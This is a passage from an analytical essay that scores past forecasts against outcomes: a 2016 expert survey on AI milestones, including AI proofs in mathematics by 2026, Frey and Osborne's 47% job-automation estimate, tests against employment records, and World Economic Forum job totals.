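Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious. Multiplying or dividing all their waiting times by 1.5 gave scores of 0.26 and 0.27, both clearly worse. (The article reverses the order of the two figures between its summary and a later passage, so it is unclear which score belongs to which change.) The worse scores suggest that the researchers' timing was about right, though part of the effect comes from rounding. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had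 used, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10% until year ten. Five tasks had reached 50% at five years or five and a half. Making the waits 1.2 times longer pushes all five past the cut-off, and their probabilities drop from 50% to 10%. A smoother method would probably have found a smaller penalty for being slightly early or late.

By Levermore's assessment, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

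### The forecasts for 2026

Half of the respondents gave probabilities for ten years ahead, which was mid-2026. Their median answers add up to about 13 tasks out of 32. The seven tasks below cover mathematics and the fields that Levermore compared. The other half of the respondents named years, and the third column shows when they expected a 50% chance.

| Task as the survey worded it | Chance by 2026 | Even chance | Result |
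|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 70% | 2019 | Met |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", when "given a video of the screen" | 70% | 2021 | Unsettled |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 55% | 2021 | Unsettled |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 50% | 2026 | Met |
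| Write a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 25% | 2023 | Met |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 5% | 2051 | Met |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", which means also "generating the theorems to prove" | 5% | 2066 | Mostly met |

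The poker forecast came true on time. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. In the same year DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. That ranking doesn't show that it could match the very best, and AlphaStar received data from the game instead of watching the screen. An outsider can't tell whether DeepMind could have met the full wording of the StarCraft forecast with another year's work.

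For the history essay, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a high-school exam that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors of the kind used in 2016 look for copied passages, and the model writes new ones. Researchers asked to name years had given a 50% chance by 2023, which was exactly right, while those asked for probabilities thought the task unlikely even by 2026.

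Chatbots also write sorting programs easily. The survey described a system given only a specification and some examples, whereas language models were trained on thousands of sorting programs. That difference is a weak reason to say they fall short of the survey's description, because such models now also find proofs nobody had written before.

Robots progressed more slowly at first. In 2022, after the even-chance date for laundry folding, a robot from researchers in Berkeley and Karlsruhe set a speed record by folding 30 to 40 garments an hour. It took almost two minutes for each T-shirt, which would be too slow for a shop assistant. Robots have improved since, but a company's video of one folding clothes isn't enough to judge the 2026 forecast, which requires comparing the robot's speed and quality with those of a typical shop employee.

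The researchers expected AI to manage laundry first, then the essay, and decades later the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, but the essay came first. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human had scored 90. One likely reason for the reversal is that language models could learn from an enormous amount of text, code and mathematics, while there was no comparable record of people folding laundry. Programs can also check many answers in code and mathematics, so a model can practise millions of times without wearing out any equipment.

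On these seven tasks, the researchers' forecasts did worse than assigning 50% to everything, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Their score is 0.30 with the most favorable verdicts on the three disputed results (StarCraft and laundry met, theorems not) and 0.50 with the opposite verdicts. Much of the error comes from the two mathematics tasks, without which the range is 0.24 to 0.34. The seven tasks were hand-picked and can't represent all 32.

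### Mathematical research

As late as August 2026, AI's best results in mathematics were mostly answers to questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Much bigger results came in the autumn. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

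On 6 October OpenAI published 372 more results from an unreleased model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% fully solve an open problem and another 27% solve special cases. They rated at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's Claude models.

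These results came a few months after the survey's ten-year mark, but they still count, because a task was feasible in mid-2026 if a leading lab could have managed it within a year. It is less clear whether the results meet the survey's full wording, which contains several conditions.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the results, but it is a poor test of whether AI worked "autonomously", because Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards the final one. Alpöge also credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The October results are better evidence of autonomy. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already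 In Shock* (2026).

The 372 results arguably amount to "routinely". OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a very high rate for major open problems, most of which had defeated everyone who tried them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The effect on the whole field also supports this reading. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

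A theorem in a top journal also has to be correct, important and readable. Correctness is the easiest of these to establish, and 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the others within days and repaired fourteen, which is normal for new mathematics. On importance, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of their own in the "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

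The Riemann proof has no version for human readers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to generate a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can learn little from the proof.

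The last condition, that the system should also come up with the theorems, is the hardest to meet. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed. The closest any system has come to meeting it was in August 2026, when Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it proved a different result and offered to write it up as a paper. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem about prime numbers. Still, one unplanned theorem doesn't show that a system can routinely choose good questions, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

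AI has therefore met the survey's requirement for proving theorems, but labs have not yet shown that it can choose which ones to prove. However, the survey asked only what a lab could do within a year, and a company with this model could very likely get it to propose theorems too. Even if labs must demonstrate both abilities, the respondents were wrong by more than thirty years about proving theorems, which sounds like the harder part.

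The respondents' probabilities were less wrong than their dates. They gave mathematical research a 5% or 10% chance by 2026, depending on how the question was asked, and they gave the Putnam 5%. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. A breakthrough in machine reasoning would produce both results, so it is fairer to treat the two forecasts as one large mistake than as two.

### How later surveys moved their dates

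Researchers repeated the survey several times, with largely the same questions from 2022 on.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey in late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, though with a slightly looser definition that included "almost every" task. The main date had hardly moved for six years when, between 2022 and 2023, it moved thirteen years earlier, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers changed their forecasts after the public had seen the same products, so their earlier dates were a poor early warning.

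Grace and colleagues found that expanding the survey from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on opinion, so the new sample doesn't explain the change. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, lower than in 2016. The expected dates for narrow tasks moved much less than the date for the broad question. On average, the dates for the 32 tasks came forward by only one year, and 11 of them moved later. If the new dates came from a careful reassessment of what AI could do, we would expect the dates for particular tasks to have changed more. A general shift in mood would explain the pattern at least as well.

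Forecasts for mathematics moved earlier, but not nearly far enough. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, around 2045, instead of the earlier forecast of 2059. They also answered a new question about when a system given a list of famous unsolved problems would solve one "without more input from humans". They expected this to take 27 years, but it took three.

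By late 2025, AI systems were already winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a panel summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the most cautious quarter gave 30%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later. The cautious experts had thought such a result unlikely even within fifteen years, though this single outcome doesn't prove that the optimists are better forecasters in general.

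In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends the sampling in detail but recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates". Grace argues that they are worth collecting because governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

Forecasters still expect the broadest milestones to be decades away. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked its panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.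 The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

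## Estimates of jobs at risk, tested against employment records

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford University, scored nearly every occupation in the United States for how easily a machine could take it over. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of American employment at high risk. By August 2019 the paper had more than 4,100 citations, and other researchers had applied its scores to countries from Finland to South Africa, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique by two economists in Melbourne. The 47% is probably the best-known figure in the debate about AI and work, but many people who quoted it didn't say what it measured.

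### How 702 occupations became 47%

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. They matched it with official employment figures for 2010 and kept 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of American jobs.

They then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought a machine could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

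To score the other 632, they needed a rule that linked the labels to something O*NET measured for every occupation. They picked nine ratings that stood for three kinds of work they expected machines to find hard:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
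- **Social intelligence:** noticing other people's reactions, negotiating, persuading, and caring for others.

A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, looked for patterns in the 70 occupations. It gives every occupation a number *f*, which is higher the more its nine ratings resemble those of the occupations labelled 1, and converts that number into a probability:

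P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An occupation with *f* = 0 gets 50%, and one with *f* = 2 gets 88%. Telemarketers got 99%, roofers 90%, editors 5.5% and oral surgeons 0.4%.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called any occupation above 70% high risk and any below 30% low risk, and added up the workers in each group. The high-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, the medium-risk ones 19% and the low-risk ones 33%.

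They also tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels were the group's own opinions, so the test shows that those opinions were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that the opinions or the resulting probabilities were accurate.

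Some of the labels look doubtful. The group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although, as Coelli and Borland point out, the job includes interpreting an organisation's finances and interviewing its staff. Assuming that data was available also left out part of the work, since much of what skilled office workers do is collect information. The need for dexterity was supposed to be a barrier to automation, but across all the occupations, those that needed more dexterity got higher probabilities of automation. This is probably because manual jobs tend to have low ratings for creativity and social skill, and those ratings outweighed the ones for dexterity.

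The estimate depends as much on the 70% cut-off as on the labels. Coelli and Borland found that the share of workers at high risk rises from 47% to 64% if the cut-off is 50%, and falls to 31% if it is 90%. The method gives no reason to prefer 47% to either of the other figures.

### "Perhaps a decade or two"

Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They wrote in the paper, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," so the 47% can be read as a claim about capability alone, not a forecast of unemployment.

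The reply is fair, but the same paper invited the other reading. It described high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline. It expected a first wave of automation to replace most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support staff and factory workers. A plateau would follow, and then a second wave would reach creative and social work. These are forecasts of what will happen to workers. (Coelli and Borland suspect that even the plateau comes from the method. A classifier of this kind, trained on a nearly even split of ones and zeros, tends to push its probabilities towards the two ends and leave few in the middle.)

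The 47% estimate is too vague to score as a claim about what machines could do. It has no firm deadline, and nobody can observe whether a machine could do every task of an occupation that people still perform. Several researchers have tested it as a forecast of lost jobs.

### Why the OECD got 9%, then 14%

People with the same job title often do different work. A bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients is harder to replace than one who only enters invoices. Frey and Osborne's method gives both the same probability of automation and counts both jobs as at risk.

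Arntz and colleagues (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to correct this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to the tasks that individual workers reported doing in an international survey, then calculated a risk for each worker. They put the share of jobs that were automatable at 9% on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

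The 47% and 9% estimates rest on the same hand labels, so the gap between them doesn't reflect different judgements about technology. Coelli and Borland also doubt that most of the gap comes from differences among workers in the same occupation, such as bookkeepers. The survey behind the 9% figure sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, which hid differences between the occupations in each group. This pushed the estimated probabilities toward the middle, so fewer jobs passed the 70% cut-off. The lower estimate shows how sensitive the 47% was to the choice of method, but it is weak evidence that the true figure was 9%.

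In 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini made a later estimate for the OECD, which put the share of jobs at risk at 14% on average and 10% in the United States. By then, estimates for the United States ranged from about a tenth of jobs to nearly half, and no change in the technology accounted for the difference.

### Did the risky jobs grow more slowly?

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared the OECD's 2018 risk scores with changes in employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Total employment grew in all of them. Growth was no slower in countries with more jobs at risk or in those that installed more robots.

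The risk scores predicted employment growth better within countries. Georgieff and Milanez divided 38 broad occupations into a riskier half and a safer half, and employment grew by 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the safer one. These averages give small and large occupations equal weight. There were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs in danger, yet their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except computing professionals, according to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a policy brief on the study.

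Coelli and Borland ran the corresponding test on Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, using 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018 and giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities themselves predicted growth better than the division into high-risk and other occupations. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of zero, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but the probabilities accounted for only about 2% of the variation in growth.

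The two economists then added an older and much simpler scheme, which labour economists had used since 2003 to sort jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. Routine mental work, mostly clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1% in the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Once the analysis included these categories, the 6.6-point effect of Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank to 2.7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Knowing in 2013 that routine office work was in trouble would therefore have given a forecaster most of the useful information in the probabilities.

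Frey and Osborne argued that the existing schemes were inadequate for the new technology, so it is fair to grade their scores on whether they improved on those schemes. Their scores were no improvement for 2013 to 2018.

### Official projections as a rival forecast

The most natural baseline for the 47% estimate is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections of employment in each American occupation. The bureau's economists start from population, economic growth and the mix of staff in each industry, and adjust for technologies already in use. Frey and Osborne thought this method would miss breakthroughs because it assumed only normal technological progress.

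In 2022 Michael Handel, a researcher at the bureau, tested it on only 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples, including fast-food workers, cashiers, paralegals and telemarketers. They made up about a fifth of American jobs. In 2008 the bureau had projected that employment in them would grow by 7.8% over ten years. It grew by 7.5%, a little faster than employment as a whole.

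Such a close match is partly luck. Handel separated the occupations threatened mainly by new robots and AI from those that older software had already affected. The first group grew by 13.9%, when the bureau had expected 8.7%, and the second by only 2.7%, when it had expected 7.1%. The two errors nearly cancelled out. For single occupations the projections were often far off:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
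|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

For the 26 occupations where Handel gives both projected and actual figures, the projections were off by an average of about 15 percentage points. Errors that large limit their use to anyone choosing a career, although the projections are a strong baseline for the labour market as a whole.

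The last row also shows why a forecast needs to identify the right cause. Frey and Osborne's ranking seems to have been most clearly right about telemarketing, which had lost half its jobs by 2018. But the bureau's researchers attributed that loss mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls. They attributed the decline in programming jobs mainly to offshoring.

An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade is 44% smaller after two decades, since 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. By Handel's count, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. For the popular reading of the 47% estimate to come true, that 47% of jobs would be lost, total employment would have to shrink at about that rate.

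In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) compared the widespread reading that AI and robots might eliminate nearly half of American jobs between 2010 and 2030 with the bureau's projection of modest change. Employment from 2010 to 2023 strongly supported the bureau's projection and showed little sign of a break with earlier trends. Frey and Osborne could object that they had never forecast such a loss, which defends their paper but not the many people who used it as a forecast.

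If "a decade or two" starts in 2013, the job-loss reading has until 2033 to come true. It is very far from doing so. American payrolls were about 15% larger at the end of 2025 than in late 2013, so almost the entire loss would have to happen in the remaining seven years.

Comparisons with the official employment projections will become harder to interpret. According to its page on the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now adjusts some of them for the expected effects of AI, so those projections no longer assume that AI makes no special difference.

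### From 2019 to 2024

The tests that stop in 2018 or 2019 end too early to measure the effects of language models. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses employment data through 2024. It also uses "applicability" scores, which a team at Microsoft derived from 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot. The scores measure how much of an occupation's work people were successfully doing with the chatbot's help. Broady and colleagues took the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, found Frey and Osborne's probabilities for 70 of the 80, and looked up how employment had changed since 2019.

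| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change | Median change | Share that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.5% | −3.5% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.4% | −7.5% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8.1% | +0.5% | 50% |

Broady and colleagues report average employment changes of −3% for high-risk occupations, −6% for moderate-risk ones and +8% for low-risk ones. At first sight, the ranking separated the low-risk occupations from the others reasonably well, though oddly the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group.

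The high-risk group's average decline was smaller than the moderate group's because of one tiny occupation, fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131%. The 36 changes in the high-risk group add up to −89 percentage points, an average of about −2.5%. Without models, the remaining 35 add up to −220, an average of about −6.3%, which is almost the same as in the moderate group.

The averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size. In two of the high-risk occupations, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and rose by 28% for industrial truck operators, who mostly drive forklifts. The simple average is a fall of 11.5%. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were about 137,000 telemarketers and 635,000 truck operators in 2019, so telemarketing lost some 70,000 jobs while truck operation gained about 178,000. Employment in the two combined rose by 14%. An unweighted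 average can be useful for judging a ranking, since each occupation is one prediction, but it is a very poor guide to how many people lost work.

The medians are more reliable than the averages, and they make the ranking look like a weaker predictor. The median low-risk occupation hardly grew, and half of the low-risk occupations shrank, compared with 58% of the high-risk ones. The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample, because they come only from the two ends of a chatbot ranking.

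The pandemic makes these employment changes harder to interpret. In 2020 employment fell by 9.5% in the occupations where Copilot was least useful and by 4.2% in those where it was most useful. Much of the first group's work is physical and done on site, so lockdowns affected it more, and its later recovery was also unrelated to automation. Online shopping grew in the same years, which increased demand for forklift drivers. Broady and colleagues don't try to separate these causes, and they say their figures can't prove that automation or AI caused any of the changes. The earlier studies avoid the pandemic, but the OECD's period began while many countries were still recovering from the financial crisis, which distorts the results in a different way.

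### Why the order held up better than the total

A ranking can survive anything that affects all occupations equally, and a total can't. Suppose that a growing population and rising incomes would add 18% to employment in every occupation, and that automation takes 12 points away from the risky half. Risky jobs then grow by 6% and safe ones by 18%, exactly as Georgieff and Milanez found. The ranking looks good, and the number of jobs is higher than before in both halves. (Attributing the whole gap to automation is generous, since trade and changing tastes also affect which jobs grow.)

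Automation can also raise employment in the occupation it affects. When machines make a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producers need extra staff for the remaining tasks. Georgieff and Hyee (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and employment*, cite a nineteenth-century example in which machines took over 98% of the work of weaving a piece of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities. Frey and Osborne deliberately left out this effect and studied only how machines could replace workers in jobs that existed in 2010.

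Converting probabilities into a job count added another error. The 47% includes every worker in each occupation above the cut-off, as if automation always eliminated whole occupations. Employers more often automate some tasks and rearrange the rest. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, and vacuuming is a good part of a cleaner's day, but the number of American maids and housekeepers fell by just 0.3% between 2008 and 2018.

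The ranking was therefore partly right. Occupations it rated as high-risk did tend to grow more slowly. But the older distinction between routine and non-routine work predicted the same pattern, and some of the ranking's most impressive correct predictions, such as the one for telemarketing, came true for other reasons.

### How language models reversed part of the ranking

In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that creative and social jobs were safe from automation because people couldn't spell out the knowledge these jobs required. To automate creativity, programmers would have to state what people value in a joke or a design clearly enough to write it into a program. Social jobs needed common sense, which was just as hard to put into words. As evidence, they noted that chatbots had so far failed to convince judges in an annual Turing test competition that they were human.

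The argument was sound for programs that people write by hand. Language models avoid the obstacle because they learn from examples instead of rules that someone has to state. GPT-4.5 has since passed as human in five-minute chats, and AI has proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 4.7% probability of automation. As a claim about what machines can do, their expectation that creative work would resist automation for "a decade or two" was wrong. They were more accurate about physical work, where they doubted that engineers would fully solve the handling of irregular objects in that time. It remains difficult for robots.

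Of the 16 occupations in the Chicago study that Frey and Osborne thought safe, 12, including writers, editors, journalists and political scientists, are among those where Copilot is most useful. Of the 36 they thought most at risk, 21, such as roofers, dishwashers and pile-driver operators, are among those where it is least useful. The ranking only partly reversed, because telemarketers, proofreaders and switchboard operators score high on both measures, and surgeons score low on both.

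Splitting the employment changes that Broady and colleagues report along both lines gives the following averages, with models left out:

| | Copilot most useful | Copilot least useful |
|---|---|---|
| High risk in 2013 | −11% (14 occupations) | −3% (21 occupations) |
| Low risk in 2013 | +2% (12 occupations) | +27% (4 occupations) |

The low-risk group's strong average growth came largely from ship engineers, oral surgeons, fire-service supervisors and specialist dentists, which all score low on both measures. The office and academic jobs that Frey and Osborne had thought safe barely grew on average, and 8 of the 12 shrank. The groups are small, the occupations in them are mostly small, and the averages are unweighted. Language models were also widely available for only two of the five years. We would expect this pattern if both scores had some predictive value, but it is far from proof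 that they do.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2019 that the number of translators would grow by 20% in ten years. It had grown by almost half in the previous decade, even as machine translation steadily improved. By 2024 the number was 9% lower, according to Broady and colleagues, but their count excluded the self-employed, whom the projection had included. Many translators are freelancers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Frey and Osborne had given translators a middling 38% probability of automation.

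Still, high scores on the newer measures have not so far meant falling employment. Georgieff and Hyee used a score based on the abilities in which AI had improved most, and found no clear link with job growth in 23 countries between 2012 and 2019. Among occupations with heavy computer use, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. In the Chicago study, total employment in the occupations where Copilot is most useful rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, despite a slight dip in the last year, and fell by about 1% where it is least useful. Employment of writers and authors, who are among the most exposed, also rose by 4%. Frey and Osborne's expectation that people would still be paid to write has so far been roughly right, although they were wrong about what machines would be able to write.

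### What has happened since ChatGPT

The shortfall of white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US traced to missing hires may or may not be due to AI. Evidence about young workers points to AI more directly. Researchers at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, found a 16% relative fall since late 2022 in the employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, as JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports. The fall is measured against a comparison group, so the actual number of these workers may have fallen by less than 16%. But a general slowdown in hiring should affect young people in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so a gap between them is harder to explain without AI than a low overall total.

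Another group at Stanford, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), compared unemployment rates across occupations and reached a less worrying conclusion. Since 2022, the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the fifth least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, we would expect unemployment to have risen more among the most exposed workers.

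Both results can be true. The official American survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. If firms keep their experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners, young people's employment in exposed occupations will fall, but the unemployment rate in those occupations will hardly change. Saffo predicted this pattern in 2014. Brookings notes that exposure scores disagree, so the answer may also depend on which score the researchers used.

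Customer service provides a more concrete test, because chatbots do much the same work as its staff. The number of American customer service representatives grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Broady and colleagues found that it fell by 7% between 2019 and 2024, already more than the 2% decline the bureau had projected for the whole decade to 2029. Offshoring and the pandemic may explain part of the fall. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 55% probability of automation, below their cut-off, so their 47% estimate excluded one of the groups now most exposed to chatbots.

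## Consultancy and employer-survey forecasts of jobs, adoption and growth

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, but not how many employers would use them. A forecast of job numbers has to account for both. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, asked large employers about their plans. The consultancies McKinsey and PwC built economic models with assumptions about how companies and consumers would adopt AI. Gartner, which sells technology research to companies, announced its totals in a press release with no description of the method.

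### Five million jobs by 2020

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecast that 15 major economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million by 2020. It based this forecast on a survey from the first half of 2015, in which executives at 371 companies said how they expected different kinds of jobs to grow or shrink over that period.

The method was one multiplication for each family of jobs. About 96.9 million people in these economies did office and administrative work, and the executives expected a decline of 4.91%:

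96.9 million × 0.0491 ≈ 4.76 million jobs lost

Office jobs alone account for two-thirds of the losses. The Forum labelled the 4.91% decline a "compound growth rate, 2015-2020", which normally means an annual rate. Five years of decline at that rate would remove 22% of office jobs, or more than 21 million. Since the Forum applied the rate only once, either the label is wrong or the headline figure covers one year's losses instead of five.

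The total also covers only some of the workers in the 15 economies. Those economies had 1.86 billion workers, but the Forum lacked comparable data for China's 770 million. Its total includes only 12 job families, which by its own figures employed about 516 million people. Farming, transport, hospitality, health care and personal care are missing, although the Forum saw "cause for optimism" about jobs in personal care. The report's preface described a modestly positive outlook for employment in most industries, but journalists received the forecast in a press release, the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), which had the net loss in its title.

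Little of this was a forecast about AI. Only 7% of the executives put AI among the top trends for their industry, and the Forum concluded that they didn't expect it to advance enough by 2020 to affect employment widely. They were right about that. The Forum also reported that customer service roles would become obsolete as companies monitored service quality online. That was wrong, as global call-centre employment kept growing until December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs.

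### From 313 companies to 133 million jobs

Two years later the forecast was much larger and pointed the other way. The World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) announced that 133 million new jobs would appear by 2022, against 75 million displaced. The calculation is in the World Economic Forum's *Preparing the Future Workforce*, a chapter of the 2018 report. It starts with 313 companies, which employed just over 15 million people and estimated how their mix of jobs would change:

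| Type of role | Share of staff, 2018 | Share of staff, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 31% | 21% |
| Emerging | 16% | 27% |

The Forum used these shares to estimate that the companies would lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. It then scaled the figures up to all large employers worldwide outside farming, which multiplied both by about 76. If the 313 companies misjudged their own plans by 100,000 jobs, the world total would therefore change by 7.6 million.

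The step before the scaling affects the result even more. In a fixed workforce of 15 million, a fall of ten percentage points is 1.5 million jobs and a rise of eleven points is 1.65 million, so the net gain would be 0.15 million rather than 0.76 million. After scaling, it would be less than 12 million instead of 58 million. The Forum's figures seem to differ because it applied the later shares to a larger workforce. According to a footnote, it used estimates of world employment for 2018 and projections for 2022.

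This can turn a net loss into a net gain, as it appears to have done in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020). Employers in that survey expected redundant roles to fall from 15.4% of their staff to 9% by 2025, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. The fall of 6.4 points is bigger than the rise of 5.7 points, yet the Forum estimated that 85 million jobs would be displaced and 97 million created.

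The net gain in jobs in the Forum's headline seems to come from an assumption that employment would grow anyway, rather than from what employers said about technology. Employers expected redundant roles to fall from 15.4% to 9% of the workforce by 2025, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. If the workforce stays at 100 people, 6.4 jobs are lost and 5.7 are gained. If it grows to 107, the 2025 percentages apply to more people, so redundant roles shrink by only 5.77 and emerging roles grow by 6.65, a net gain of about 0.9. A workforce that grows from about 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion reproduces both of the Forum's totals, but with a fixed workforce of 1.47 billion, the same answers from employers give a net loss of about 10 million jobs.

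The World Economic Forum has since published two more sets of totals, in *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* and *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*.

| Edition | Deadline | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
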